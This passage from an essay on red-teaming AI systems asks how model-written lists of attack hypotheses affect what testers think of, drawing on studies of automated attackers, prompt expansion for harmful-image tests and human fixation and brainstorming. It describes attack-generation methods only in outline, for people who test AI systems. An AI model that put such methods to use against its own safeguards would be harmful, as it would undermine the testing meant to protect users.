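Combining models probably adds some variety. Jiang and colleagues pooled the answers of 25 models and found that the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models on average. All 50 would come from one model if the models had nothing in common, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that they would come from about 22 if the models were interchangeable. Eight is closer to one than to 22, although nobody knows what number to expect from 25 models with different ideas.

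### What automated attackers produce

Programs that write attacks provide closer evidence about attack hypotheses than metaphors do. Tava trained one model to attack another in three separate runs, rewarding the attacker only for success. Before and after training, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 unwanted behaviours, and Tava measured the mean embedding distance between attacks aimed at the same behaviour. After 12 rounds of training, this distance had fallen by 37 to 39%. The share of behaviours for which the first attack succeeded rose from at most 4% to between 58 and 85%, so the success rate alone would not have revealed the loss of variety.

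Part of the loss came from the attacks growing longer. Among attacks of similar length, the loss was 28 to 32%, with confidence intervals of 16 to 46%. The narrowing also took time to appear, and in two runs spread first rose as much as 66% above its starting level. Tava decided to stop training after seeing interim results, so the intervals may be too optimistic. There was also no comparison with an attacker trained in another way.

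The number of kinds of attack fell less than the spread did. Tava's software sorted the successful attacks into seven families. The effective number of families, calculated from their combined shares across runs, fell about 20%, from 3.8 early in training to 3.0 at the end. But the runs differed a lot. One family accounted for 79% of successes at the end of one run and only 32% in another.

A model that writes a list on request has no such reward, so the 37 to 39% loss doesn't directly apply. But a team could create similar pressure by hand. If a leader keeps the suggestions that worked last time and asks the model for more like them, each new list will probably resemble past successes more closely.

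Other researchers have tried to increase variety. In the technical evaluation in *PersonaTeaming*, by Deng and colleagues, a model rewrote test prompts in the voice of a character, either a red-teaming expert or an ordinary user. The researchers either wrote a character in advance and kept it throughout, or had the model generate new ones to suit each prompt. The scores below are averages over six target models.

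| Characters used for rewriting | Diversity score | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.592 | 15% |
| Generated ordinary users | 0.670 | 16% |
| Generated experts | 0.632 | 22% |
| Two fixed ordinary users | 0.565 and 0.633 | 14% and 13% |
| Two fixed experts | 0.553 and 0.580 | 21% and 26% |

Generated users raised diversity by 13%, while both fixed experts lowered it, so changing the character matters more than having one. But diversity here is the word-overlap score from the previous section, which can rise even if all the prompts test the same weakness.

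An earlier version of the work, *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025), gives some reason to think that more than vocabulary changed. It also compared each successful prompt with its most similar unsuccessful one and used embeddings to measure how varied those differences were. Generated users raised this figure from 0.92 to 1.11. Nobody counted the kinds of failure that the prompts exposed, so any gain in coverage is unknown.

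In *From Seed to Harvest*, Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) used a method called Seed2Harvest to expand a set of 1,000 prompts that people had written to make image generators produce harmful pictures. The researchers identified seven strategies in the writers' notes, then had four language models rewrite each prompt using every strategy. An automatic filter kept the most dissimilar versions, leaving 27,650 new prompts. Entropy rose from 5.28 to 7.48 bits, equivalent to going from 39 equally common categories to about 179.

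Those categories are place names, however. The original prompts mentioned 58 places and the expanded set mentioned 535, but the expanded set was 28 times larger. One of the seven strategies was also to vary the location, so the measure partly reflects the models following an instruction. A fairer comparison uses about 1,000 prompts that the models wrote after seeing the human examples but not the strategies. This set was roughly the same size as the original and mentioned 186 places, about three times as many, with an entropy of 6.34 bits.

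The number of strategies stayed at seven because people had supplied them all, but the models could combine them with types of harm more thoroughly. Seven strategies and four types of harm make 28 combinations, and the human prompts didn't cover four of these. The method fills such gaps automatically, although Quaye and colleagues don't report how often the four new combinations worked. They also warn that if the human examples lack variety, expansion may amplify the examples' biases instead of finding new weaknesses.

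### Prompting for variety

One well-studied way for a team leader to get more varied lists from a commercial model is to split the request into steps. The model first lists short titles, then checks whether they are different and bold, revises them, and only then writes descriptions. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024) found that GPT-4's product ideas were less varied than those of human groups when it was prompted in the ordinary way, but nearly as varied when it followed these steps.

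Later results suggest a smaller benefit. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how quickly a list gains new categories as it grows. Having the model work in steps raised the rate by 8%, from 1.023 to 1.105 categories per idea. When the model was playing an ordinary person, working in steps raised the rate from 0.875 to 0.930, a difference that could be due to chance. The rate was lower when the model played a person than it was by default, so characters may make each list narrower even if they make the lists differ from one another.

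Another technique is verbalized sampling, in which the user asks the model for several answers with a probability for each, then draws from that set. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents it as a way to avoid the model's tendency towards typical answers without retraining. A red-team leader could deliberately keep some of the answers marked as unlikely. The model writes these probabilities as part of its answer, so it is better to treat them as a rough ranking than as real odds.

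Simply asking for unusual ideas also has an effect. *IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 prompts on five models, using design problems that ranged from irrigation systems to political campaigns. Some prompts followed elaborate methods from engineering and design. Short instructions to go beyond obvious answers were among the best prompts for novelty and beat most of the elaborate methods.

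When Carichon and colleagues added a surprising adjective to the problem, the ideas became less typical but more similar to one another. A red-team leader who asks for "bizarre" failures could likewise get a list of unusual but less varied ideas. Ideas from the five models also remained similar across models under every type of prompt, and they leaned strongly towards digital technology. This comparison also lacks a human baseline, so it doesn't show whether people would avoid the same pattern.

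Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar limit when they reworded their metaphor requests. With the two strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. Embedding measures of diversity rose sharply, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that was not statistically significant. The share of answers they could not classify roughly doubled, so the true change in the number of ideas is hard to determine.

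Constraints can block the usual answers more directly. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) includes prompts that require a product to fold flat into an envelope or work without electricity. A red-team leader could likewise ask for failures that involve two users, appear only after a week of use, or need no hostile intent. The person choosing the constraints then supplies part of the variety, as people did with Seed2Harvest's strategies.

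Meincke also recommends trying five different models. How a team combines them matters. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026), five leading models from different companies took turns adding to one list of scientific ideas, and the group scored below the best single model. Each model could see everything written before its turn, so the result is weak evidence about lists that models write separately. Separate lists would at least stop one model's opening ideas from influencing the others, but someone would have to remove the duplicates.

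### What a list can supply

Before handing out a list, a red-team leader can run the same request ten times in separate conversations and group the ideas by type. If the last few runs add almost no new types, repeating that request with that model will add little more. A different request or model might still produce new types, and the system under test might have failures that none of these lists would include.

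Model-generated lists are most dependable for well-known kinds of failure and for combining them with many places, languages and types of user. They are much less dependable for rare kinds of failure, which may take hundreds of draws to appear, and for tests that depend on private experience. The Korean tutor, for example, built a test from colleagues' remarks about parents, which a model could use only if similar remarks were in its training text or prompt. A finished list doesn't show such omissions, and twenty polished items look equally complete whether they cover twenty kinds of failure or five.

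A list's variety doesn't determine how much it adds to a particular team. A list with twenty kinds of ideas adds nothing if the testers had already thought of them all. A repetitive list with five kinds can still widen the team's range if one is new to everyone.

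## What reading a list does to one person's ideas

A list can give a tester an idea they would have missed and still leave them with fewer ideas of their own. Psychologists have described three processes that could cause this loss: anchoring, fixation and part-list cueing. A fourth, cognitive stimulation, has the opposite effect, because other people's ideas can remind a reader of things they would not have thought of alone. In most of the experiments on these processes, students estimated quantities, designed toys and household devices, or recalled words. None of the experiments involved testing an AI system, so the implications for red-teaming are predictions.

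### Anchoring on a number

Anchoring is the pull of a first value on later judgments. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) demonstrated it in *Judgment under Uncertainty* by spinning a wheel of fortune in front of participants. The participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people given the number 10 and 45% among people given 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

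People also anchor on their own unfinished work. Two groups of high school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 2,250 when the sequence started with 8 and 512 when it started with 1. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to people multiplying the first few numbers and then adjusting the result too little.

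Both experiments concern quantities. A list of attack hypotheses may include some too, such as a severity score beside each item. A tester who sees a hypothesis scored 2 out of 10 will probably judge it less serious than a tester who sees it scored 8, and may not test it. That would change which hypotheses the tester pursues but not stop the tester from thinking of others.

Some researchers also use "anchoring" for staying close to a suggested idea, which design researchers would call fixation. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the term this way in *Creative Momentum Transfer*. They asked 247 people for ways to reduce plastic pollution and showed most of them two or three suggestions written by GPT-4. The embedding distance between each person's text and the suggestions averaged 0.59 for people who had seen suggestions labelled as AI-generated from the start, and 0.84 for people who had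 seen none.

Evidence for one effect is not evidence for the other, so the wheel-of-fortune experiment doesn't show whether a list of attacks will limit the kinds of attack a tester imagines. A number pulls an estimate up or down a single scale, so a researcher can detect anchoring by giving two groups different numbers. A reader might reuse any of an idea's many features, and detecting that requires a comparison with people who never saw the idea.

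### Fixation on an example

Fixation is when people reuse features of an example they have seen, even when trying to be original. Jansson and Smith demonstrated it in 1991 by asking engineering students and professional designers to design products such as a spill-proof disposable cup and a measuring cup for blind people, after showing some of them an example design. Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993) summarise the results in *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*. People who had seen an example were more likely to use its features, including unsuitable ones and ones they had been told to avoid. When the example measuring cup had no overflow device, they also tended to leave the device out of their own designs. If the same thing happens in red-teaming, a tester who reads a list could miss hypotheses that the list leaves out.

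Those participants may have copied because they couldn't think of another design that would work. Smith and colleagues removed that difficulty by asking 94 students to invent toys and creatures for an imaginary planet. These inventions didn't have to solve any practical problem. Before each 20-minute task, some students looked at three examples for 90 seconds. The example creatures all had four legs, antennae and a tail, and the example toys all involved a ball, electronics and vigorous activity.

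| Feature | Share of designs, no examples | Share of designs, after examples |
|---|---|---|
| Creature with a tail | 15% | 37% |
| Creature with antennae | 5% | 17% |
| Creature with four legs | 14% | 19% |
| Toy with a ball | 11% | 31% |
| Toy involving vigorous activity | 23% | 39% |
| Toy with electronics | 30% | 35% |

The increases for four legs and electronics could be due to chance, and most creatures still had no tail even after students saw the examples. Both groups produced about three designs per person in each task, so counting ideas would not have revealed the effect. Smith and colleagues did not count how many kinds of design each student produced, so the results are only indirect evidence that individual students' range was smaller.

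A second experiment, with 91 students, tested whether the effect wears off. When students drew creatures immediately after seeing the examples, the three features appeared in 42% of designs on average, compared with 19% among students who saw no examples. After a 23-minute delay, the figures were 26% and 10%. The gap shrank from 23 points to 16, but a change of that size could be due to chance.

In a third experiment, Smith and colleagues told some students to make their creatures as different from the examples as possible. The three features appeared in 33% of these students' designs on average, compared with 25% for students who saw the examples without this instruction and 16% for students who saw none. The researchers conclude that people copy unintentionally and that instructions to be different do not help. But each group had only 20 students, and even the difference between seeing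 examples and seeing none was not statistically significant in this experiment. With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the instruction.

Later work suggests that some warnings do help. In Maier, Onarheim and Friis-Olivarius's *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods*, 12 teams of master's students worked on Jansson and Smith's design problems, and the teams that had first learned about fixation copied fewer elements. George and Wiley (2020) found in *Need Something Different?* that showing people unoriginal ideas and warning them to avoid them can lead to more original ones. A red-team leader might therefore get more from explaining fixation, or from labeling the listed ideas as already taken, than from asking testers to be creative.

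Fixation can also extend to features people haven't seen. When Marsh, Bink and Hicks (1999) showed participants examples whose shared features all suggested hostility, the participants' creations included hostile features that appeared in none of the examples. If every item on a red-team list involves a malicious user, a tester may invent new kinds of malice and overlook failures that affect honest users. Removing copied items from the tester's hypotheses would not reveal this influence.

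Not every experiment finds fixation. In *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation*, Perttula and Liikkanen (2006) gave 16 engineering students 20 minutes to invent devices for watering house plants. Half of the students had four varied example designs available during the task, but they did not use the principles in those designs significantly more often than the others did. The two groups also covered almost the same number of solution categories per person (12.9 with examples and 13.0 without). Eight people per group is too few to rule out a moderate effect. Perttula and Liikkanen also note that their examples differed from one another and that their students produced far more ideas than those in earlier studies, so fixation may fade as people keep going.

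The same paper reports that students who saw examples covered 6 new categories while the others covered 13, but much of this difference comes from the scoring. The scoring excluded every category found in the examples from the first group's total and none from the second group's, although the second group had used many of the same categories. Perttula and Liikkanen partly acknowledge this with what they call the sampling probability effect, in which people who see common solutions lose the chance to add those solutions themselves.

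### Forgetting the rest of the set

Part-list cueing is a memory effect in which seeing some items of a set makes the others harder to recall. Slamecka discovered it in 1968 in a series of experiments. People studied a list of words and then tried to recall them, and those who received half the words as hints remembered fewer of the other half than people who received no hints.

*Deceitful Hints* (Pepe, Moyer and colleagues, 2023) combined results from 109 samples with 5,605 participants. A typical person given some of the words as hints recalled fewer of the remaining words than about 69% of people without hints, a loss of about half a standard deviation. The loss was much smaller in 13 samples from unpublished dissertations (0.18 standard deviations) than in published experiments of the same design (0.45), so the published figures are probably too high.

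The effect has several possible explanations, with different implications for a tester who puts the list away. One is that people recall things in their own order, which the hints disrupt. If so, the missing items should return once the hints are gone, and in some experiments they did. Another is that reading the hints suppresses the memory of the other items, which would explain why they did not return in other experiments.

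A third explanation is that the hints compete with everything else. Roediger, in *Inhibition in recall from cueing with recall targets*, found that people recalled fewer additional words when they received category names with some of the words than when they received category names alone. Roediger proposed that seeing a word strengthens its link to the category and makes the other words less accessible. In a simple version of this account, each idea $j$ has a strength $s_j$, and the chance that the next idea to come to mind is missing from the list $L$ is

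$$P(\text{unlisted}) = \frac{\sum_{j \notin L} s_j}{\sum_j s_j} .$$

Suppose a tester knows ten kinds of failure, all equally likely to come to mind, and five of them are on the list. Without the list, the chance that the tester's next idea is an unlisted kind is 50%. If reading the list makes each listed kind three times as likely to come to mind as each unlisted one, that chance falls to 5/20, or 25%. In eight attempts, which can repeat a kind, the tester would think of an average of 2.8 of the five unlisted kinds without the list and 1.7 with it. The tripling is an invented figure, but the example shows how a tester could lose ideas without copying anything.

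Recalling a word list is very different from red-teaming. Participants in the standard experiment recall words they studied minutes earlier, while testers draw on years of experience. Pepe and colleagues found that the loss shrinks as the delay between study and recall grows. Results for general knowledge are also mixed. Hints impaired recall of celebrity names in one experiment. For US states, one study found a loss and another found no significant effect, and for some subjects recall improved. Pepe and colleagues mention that example solutions have similarly impaired problem-solving, which would be closer to red-teaming, but they describe that research as sparse.

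Being unable to recall an idea may also make the danger seem smaller. Tversky and Kahneman observe that people can badly underestimate a risk when some possible dangers do not come to mind. Other researchers later examined this possibility with fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways a system can fail.

### How another person's idea can help

The case for reading a list is based on the same view of memory. Nijstad and Stroebe (2006), in *How the group affects the mind*, describe idea generation as a repeated search through associative memory, where related pieces of knowledge are linked. In each search, a person first activates knowledge relevant to the problem, then uses it to produce ideas. In this model, someone else's idea helps at the first stage by activating knowledge that the person would not have reached from the problem alone.

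For example, a former teacher testing an AI maths tutor might read that the tutor could accept a wrong answer from a confident pupil. This reminds the teacher of pupils who reached the right answer by a faulty method, and the teacher wonders whether the tutor would notice the fault. The new hypothesis concerns a different failure and comes from the teacher's own knowledge, which the list brought to mind.

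Computer simulations in *Making Group Brainstorming More Effective* suggest that people who exchange ideas can reach some that they would be unlikely to reach alone. A simulation can show that this is possible, but not how often it happens. Perttula and Liikkanen looked for this effect in their plant-watering experiment by having students think aloud. Of the 47 new partial solutions from students given examples, 13 (28%) came just after the student had mentioned an example. Some of those students might have found the same solutions anyway.

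Perttula and Liikkanen cite brainstorming experiments by Dugosh and Paulus as evidence that examples both stimulate and interfere with people's thinking. They add that earlier studies had not found enough stimulation to measurably increase the variety of people's ideas over a whole session. Interference can also outweigh stimulation. *When AI Joins the Brainstorm* (La Scala, Berney and colleagues, 2025) reports a classroom experiment with 96 students in which some groups included a language model that contributed its own ideas. The model's ideas were more original than the students', but students who saw them produced fewer and less original ideas themselves. *The Psychologist* describes an experiment by Kohn and Smith in which groups reading one another's ideas covered fewer categories than people working separately.

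### When a list narrows and when it widens

People seem to reuse familiar examples most. Reviewing earlier work, Perttula and Liikkanen report that people copied most when examples contained common ideas, and that Purcell and Gero observed fixation only when an example used principles from the designer's own field. This matters because model-written lists are strongest on well-known kinds of failure. Reusing a common idea does little harm if testers would have had it anyway, but developing five versions of it takes time they could have spent on something else.

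Unusual examples are more promising. *The Impact of Examples on Creative Design* (Agogué, Kazakçi and colleagues, 2011) compared "restrictive" examples, which keep to conventional solutions, with "expansive" ones, which depart from them. People who saw restrictive examples proposed less original solutions.

The number of items appears to matter less than how alike they are. Studies have found part-list cueing with as few as four hints and as many as 42, and Pepe and colleagues found no significant relationship between the number of hints and the size of the loss. Smith and colleagues used three examples that shared the same features and found fixation, while Perttula and Liikkanen used four varied examples and did not. The tasks were different, so this comparison is only suggestive. A list of twenty similar items would probably still be worse than one of five different items, especially since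 it takes longer to read.

The subject of the items probably determines which ideas they block. In some of the experiments that Pepe and colleagues review, hints reduced recall only when they came from the same category as the missing items. A list of privacy failures might therefore make other privacy failures harder to think of without affecting a tester's ideas about faulty arithmetic. Items far from the task should block fewer ideas, but they may also prompt fewer, because the reader has to connect them to the system under test.

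Reading a list after trying the task alone should be safer, since the list cannot block ideas the tester has already written down. People also tend to produce their most common ideas first, so by the time they read the list, they have fewer easy ideas left to lose. But late reading does not prevent copying. Fan and colleagues showed some participants the suggestions only before a second round of writing. These participants' texts then moved closer to the suggestions, by as much as 0.23 on the study's distance measure, and their creativity ratings rose by up to 0.88 points on a seven-point scale. Fan and colleagues describe this as a pivot towards more divergent thinking, but their distance measure shows that people moved towards the AI's ideas, not how varied their writing was.

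Judges also gave higher average quality scores to people who saw labelled suggestions from the start (6.01) than to people who saw none (4.94). Kulkarni, Dow and Klemmer (2012) also argue for the benefits of examples in *Early and Repeated Exposure to Examples Improves Creative Work*.

Jansson and Smith observed fixation in professional designers, so expertise doesn't protect people from it, but it may change what they copy. Perttula and Liikkanen note that psychology students reproduced the physical details of examples, while designers in other experiments reproduced the underlying principles. An experienced red-teamer might likewise keep a method from the list but change the setting, wording and type of user, so the resulting hypothesis would look original unless someone classified it by method.

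Some people may also be better at using a list. *The effects of individual cognitive ability and idea stimulation* (2006) reports that people with high cognitive ability did better after seeing high-quality ideas and worse after seeing low-quality ones, while people with low ability did poorly either way. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, people who could list more uses for a brick got higher creativity ratings than those who listed fewer, but only among participants who saw the AI's suggestions. Neither result is about expertise in the task itself, but both suggest that a poor list could do the most harm to a team's most capable testers.

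### Predictions for a tester with twenty hypotheses

Suppose a tester of the maths tutor reads twenty hypotheses with severity scores, and nearly all of them involve a pupil trying to trick the tutor. Each of the four processes would change what the tester does next in a different way. These predictions are extrapolated from other tasks, and comparing the tester with others who saw no list, or saw different scores, could prove any of them wrong.

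| Process | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | The tester's severity ratings move towards the scores on the list | Testers who see different scores give the same ratings |
| Fixation | A larger share of the tester's own hypotheses involve trickery | Trickery is just as common among testers without the list |
| Part-list cueing | The tester thinks of fewer unlisted kinds of trick | Testers without the list think of no more of them |
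| Cognitive stimulation | An unusual item leads to a new kind of hypothesis | Testers without the list reach that kind just as often |

The same tester could experience both fixation and part-list cueing, and might write many variations on the listed tricks while forgetting others. The number of hypotheses would then rise or stay level while the number of kinds of hypotheses fell.

The two processes also imply conflicting advice about whether to keep the list in view. Perttula and Liikkanen suggest that people can avoid accidental copying more easily when the examples are still visible, because they can check where an idea came from. The part-list cueing experiments in which memory recovered are a reason to put the list away. A tester could do both by thinking without the list and then checking the new hypotheses against it, although nobody has shown that this works for red-teaming.

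Whether a list is worth reading depends on how many of their own ideas people lose and how many new ones the list prompts. The invented team of five benefited from the list only if each member kept at least three of their four individual ideas. A member who keeps two and gains a new one from reading the list contributes as much as one who keeps three, but only if the list prompts a different idea in each member.

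## What changes when a whole team reads the same list

The hypothetical team of five covered a narrower range because its members gave up some of their own ideas. A team's range can also narrow without anyone forgetting an idea, if its testers choose the same hypotheses more often.

### The expected range of a team

Let $p_{ih}$ be the chance that tester $i$ considers hypothesis $h$, where each $h$ is a different kind. If the testers choose independently, the chance that all of them miss $h$ is $\prod_i (1 - p_{ih})$. The expected pooled range is therefore

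$$\sum_h \Big[ 1 - \prod_i (1 - p_{ih}) \Big] .$$

Suppose there are 100 possible hypotheses and each of ten testers has time to consider ten of them. If they choose at random, every $p_{ih}$ is 0.1, and the chance that all ten testers miss a given hypothesis is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. The team can expect to consider about 65 of the 100 hypotheses, because many of its 100 choices are repeats.

Each tester still considers ten hypotheses, but now everyone gets the same list of 20 and takes seven from it and three from the other 80. The chance that a tester considers a given hypothesis is 7/20 if it is on the list and 3/80 if it isn't. On average, the team considers 19.7 of the listed hypotheses and 25.4 of the others, about 45 in total.

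Most of the loss comes from testers choosing listed hypotheses that a colleague has already chosen. If each tester took only four from the list, the team would still consider about 18 of the 20. Taking seven each would add only about two more, whereas using those three extra choices on the 80 unlisted hypotheses would add about 18.

Giving each tester a different random list of 20 brings the pooled range back to about 65, even if everyone still takes seven hypotheses from their list and three from elsewhere. Each hypothesis has a 20% chance of being on a given tester's list, so the chance that the tester considers it is (0.2 × 7/20) + (0.8 × 3/80) = 0.1, the same as with no list. Lists from one language model would overlap more than random lists do, so the recovery would probably be smaller in practice.

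### When a shared list widens the range

The example so far overstates how much a team without a list would cover, because real testers don't choose at random. If unaided testers each take seven of their ten hypotheses from the same 20 obvious ones, they together cover about 45 different hypotheses.

A shared list of 20 non-obvious hypotheses could help this team. If each tester takes four from the list, four from the obvious hypotheses and two from the remaining 60, the team considers about 18 of the listed ones, 18 of the obvious ones and 17 of the rest, so the pooled range rises to about 53. But if the list only repeats the 20 obvious hypotheses and each tester takes nine of them, the pooled range falls to about 29.

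| Situation | Each tester's ten choices | Expected pooled range |
|---|---|---|
| No list, random choice | 10 from all 100 | 65 |
| Shared list, otherwise random choice | 7 from the list, 3 from the other 80 | 45 |
| Different random lists | 7 from their own list, 3 from the other 80 | 65 |
| No list, testers favour the obvious | 7 obvious, 3 from the other 80 | 45 |
| Shared list of non-obvious hypotheses | 4 from the list, 4 obvious, 2 from the other 60 | 53 |
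| Shared list of obvious hypotheses | 9 from the list, 1 from the other 80 | 29 |

Whether a shared list helps therefore depends on what the testers would have considered anyway and on what the list contains. Model-written lists are most reliable for well-known kinds of failure, so a leader who hands one out unedited risks the result in the last row.

The same formula gives expected coverage if the sum includes only the hypotheses that match real failures. With random choice and no list, the team has a 65% chance of considering any given failure. With the shared list, the chance is 99% for a listed failure and 32% for an unlisted one. The list would have to contain about half of the real failure types to keep coverage at 65%, but a random list of 20 would contain only a fifth of them.

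The effect of a shared list also depends on team size. Suppose the list saves each tester so much effort that they consider 14 hypotheses instead of ten, 11 from the list and three from elsewhere. Two testers then consider about 22 different hypotheses between them, compared with 19 if they choose at random without a list. Three testers consider about 27 either way. Ten testers consider about 45 with the list and 65 without it, because the extra choices all come from the list and the team has already considered nearly everything on it. A trial with two testers could therefore make a list look useful even if it would narrow what a team of ten considers.

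### The same reversal in an experiment

Oppenheimer and Patterson (2025), in *Thinking outside the box means thinking outside the search engine*, found this pattern in data from 244 students. Each student had three minutes to list uses for an umbrella or a shield, with or without Google, which had not yet added AI summaries to its results. The top result for umbrellas was a page of ten uses, so the students who searched had something close to a shared list.

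Students with Google listed an average of 9.7 uses for an umbrella, and students without it listed 7.8. Oppenheimer and Patterson then formed nominal groups by repeatedly drawing students at random and pooling their answers. Groups of up to eight covered more distinct uses with Google, but groups of nine or more covered more without it.

Of the 68 students who searched Google for umbrella uses, 13 began with the same three uses in the same order. Thirty-one uses came from only one student each. Of these, 20 came from the 55 students without Google and 11 from the 68 with it, so students without Google supplied more than twice as many per person.

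The results for shields are harder to explain. Google suggested only two uses, and the students who searched listed slightly fewer than the others (5.9 versus 6.5), a difference that could be due to chance. Groups without Google covered more uses at every group size. But the students with Google gave a larger share of the rarer answers, which is the opposite of what convergence would produce. They may have listed fewer uses because they lost time searching.

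A cleaner test comes from an earlier experiment by Oliva and Storm, in which 297 people listed up to five uses for each of four household objects. About 81% of the lists reached the limit of five, and people with and without Google listed the same number of uses on average, so any difference between pooled groups must come mainly from overlap. Oppenheimer and Patterson had five coders sort the answers into distinct uses, each in their own way. In all 20 combinations of object and coder, the advantage moved towards people without Google as the groups grew. The result therefore doesn't depend on how finely a coder draws the categories, though these aren't 20 independent confirmations, because the same people supplied all the answers.

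It is less certain whether the lost ideas were good. Groups without Google usually had more highly rated ideas, but the two raters disagreed too much for Oppenheimer and Patterson to average their scores. The students also chose their own searches. In Dolan's *Cognitive fixation from Google searches hurts a team's ability to innovate* (2025), Oppenheimer says people might learn to search in ways that help the group.

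### Talking, typing and reading

Research on group brainstorming also compares people who share ideas with people who don't. Taylor, Berry and Block established the usual design in 1958. They compared groups who talked with nominal groups, made up of the same number of people working alone, and counted duplicate ideas only once. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 such experiments. The nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them. The other four, all with groups of two, found no difference.

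In Diehl and Stroebe's first experiment, 48 German schoolboys spent 15 minutes suggesting ways to improve relations between Germans and foreign workers. They worked alone or in groups of four and expected the researchers to assess either each person's ideas or the group's total.

| Expected assessment | Distinct ideas, talking groups | Distinct ideas, nominal groups | Good ideas, talking groups | Good ideas, nominal groups |
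|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 32 | 84 | 3 | 13 |
| Collective | 24 | 65 | 2 | 6 |

These are counts of distinct ideas, not kinds of ideas, so they show a loss of output more directly than a loss of range.

A shared list would probably do much less damage than a conversation, because readers don't have to wait for anyone. Diehl and Stroebe's fourth experiment traced most of the loss to production blocking, in which people have to wait while others speak. Lack of time can't explain the loss, since the talking groups in their first experiment had voiced over 90% of their ideas after 10 to 12 minutes. People may forget ideas while they wait, or decide they aren't worth mentioning. Mullen, Johnson and Salas (1991), in *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, combined the results of earlier experiments and found smaller losses when people wrote their ideas down than when they spoke them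 into a recorder.

Some of the other causes could still affect people who read a list. In an experiment by Harkins and Petty that Diehl and Stroebe describe, people wrote uses for an object on cards and put the cards in a shared container. They produced more ideas when they believed each group member had a different object, presumably because their own contribution seemed harder to replace. Testers who know that everyone has the same list may similarly assume that a colleague will think of whatever they miss. Collaros and Anderson found that people offered the fewest ideas when they believed everyone else in the group was experienced. A list that testers regard as expert work might discourage them in the same way, although nobody in that experiment read a list.

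Kohn and Smith (2010), in *Collaborative fixation*, came closer to testing the effect of reading. Fradera (2011) recounts in *Stuck on your ideas* that students spent 20 minutes at computers typing ways to improve their university. Half could read the ideas of three other people in a chat window. The others worked alone, and Kohn and Smith later pooled their ideas to form "nominal groups". The nominal groups covered a wider range of categories, perhaps because they had more ideas overall.

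The second experiment separated the two. Each student chatted with one partner, who secretly worked for the researchers and sent between one and 20 ideas from the most common categories. Students who received many of these ideas produced about as many of their own as the other students did, but in fewer categories. They rarely reached the uncommon categories that the partner had left out. If a whole team received the same common ideas, its pooled range would probably shrink as each individual's did, because its members would otherwise have differed in the uncommon categories.

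The effect may be temporary. In a third experiment, students saw common ideas during the first half of the session. Those who then spent five minutes on an unrelated task produced 86% more ideas in the second half, in 57% more categories, than those who continued without a break. However, the dissertation *An examination of fixation in brainstorming* describes its own findings on breaks as mixed, so a break doesn't reliably remove the effect.

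### What a team gains by sharing

People usually share ideas to get better results sooner, but brainstorming experiments seldom measure whether sharing achieves this. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, measured it in a two-week programming contest. They randomly assigned 733 people to three separate groups, all working on software to analyse genetic sequences. In the closed group, nobody could see anyone else's code. In the open group, participants could immediately see every submission and its score. The third group was closed for the first week and open for the second.

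| Outcome | Closed | Closed, then open | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted code | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

The open group tried 30% fewer approaches than the closed group, but its best score was far better. Its members reported working ten hours on average, compared with 14 in the closed group. If the 60% who answered the survey were typical, the people who submitted code in the open group worked roughly half as many hours in total as those in the closed group. The gains were mostly among the strongest entries, since the open group's median score was slightly lower.

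Part of the narrowing came from lower participation in the open group, but its members also seem to have converged. If people choose independently, a smaller group should have fewer repeats and therefore more distinct approaches per person. Yet both groups tried just under 0.6 distinct approaches for each person who submitted code. The open group's submissions were also more concentrated. The effective number of approaches, calculated from the chance that two submissions use the same one, was about 6.7 in the open group and 10.1 in the closed group.

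Sharing may have caused the lower participation, because people have less reason to work on something that rivals can copy immediately. Boudreau and Lakhani tried to offset this by giving half of the open group's prize money to people whose code the winners had used. The two groups therefore differed in their rewards as well as in what they could see. Each arrangement also ran only once, so one unusually good early submission could have changed a whole group's result.

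In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) repeated their comparison many times on a smaller problem. Groups of three looked for the shortest route through 25 cities, and each person had 17 attempts. Some saw the other two members' latest routes and distances on every attempt after the first, some saw them on every third attempt, and some never saw them.

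| Sharing | Distinct routes per group | Groups that found the shortest route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5 | 44% |
| Every third attempt | 27.5 | 48% |
| Constant | 21.4 | 33% |

Constant sharing improved the average route, because people with poor routes could copy better ones, but it made the group's best route worse. Occasional sharing improved the average by about as much without harming the best. Groups found the shortest route 48% of the time with occasional sharing and 44% of the time with no sharing, but that difference could be due to chance.

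Occasional sharing let weak members catch up, but it also helped the person with the best route in the group, who improved most on the attempts when the others' routes were visible. Those routes were worse overall but contained correct stretches that the best route lacked. Under constant sharing, the routes had become too alike to offer as many of these stretches. A red-teamer with a successful attack might likewise learn something from a colleague's failed one, if the colleague had been trying something different.

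People can also narrow their search by returning to their own earlier work. When Bernstein and colleagues let participants reload their best previous route with one click, the number of distinct routes fell by 20 to 29%. The average route improved, but occasional sharing lost its advantage, with all three arrangements finding the shortest route in 38 to 39% of trials. A red team that keeps a library of its best attacks could narrow its testing in the same way, even without a model-written list.

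These gains may not carry over to a list of untested hypotheses. The programmers could see which code scored well, and the people planning routes could see which routes were short. A model-written list usually contains guesses, with no results to show which are worth copying. Testers who read it can still converge, but they have less to guide them toward good ideas.

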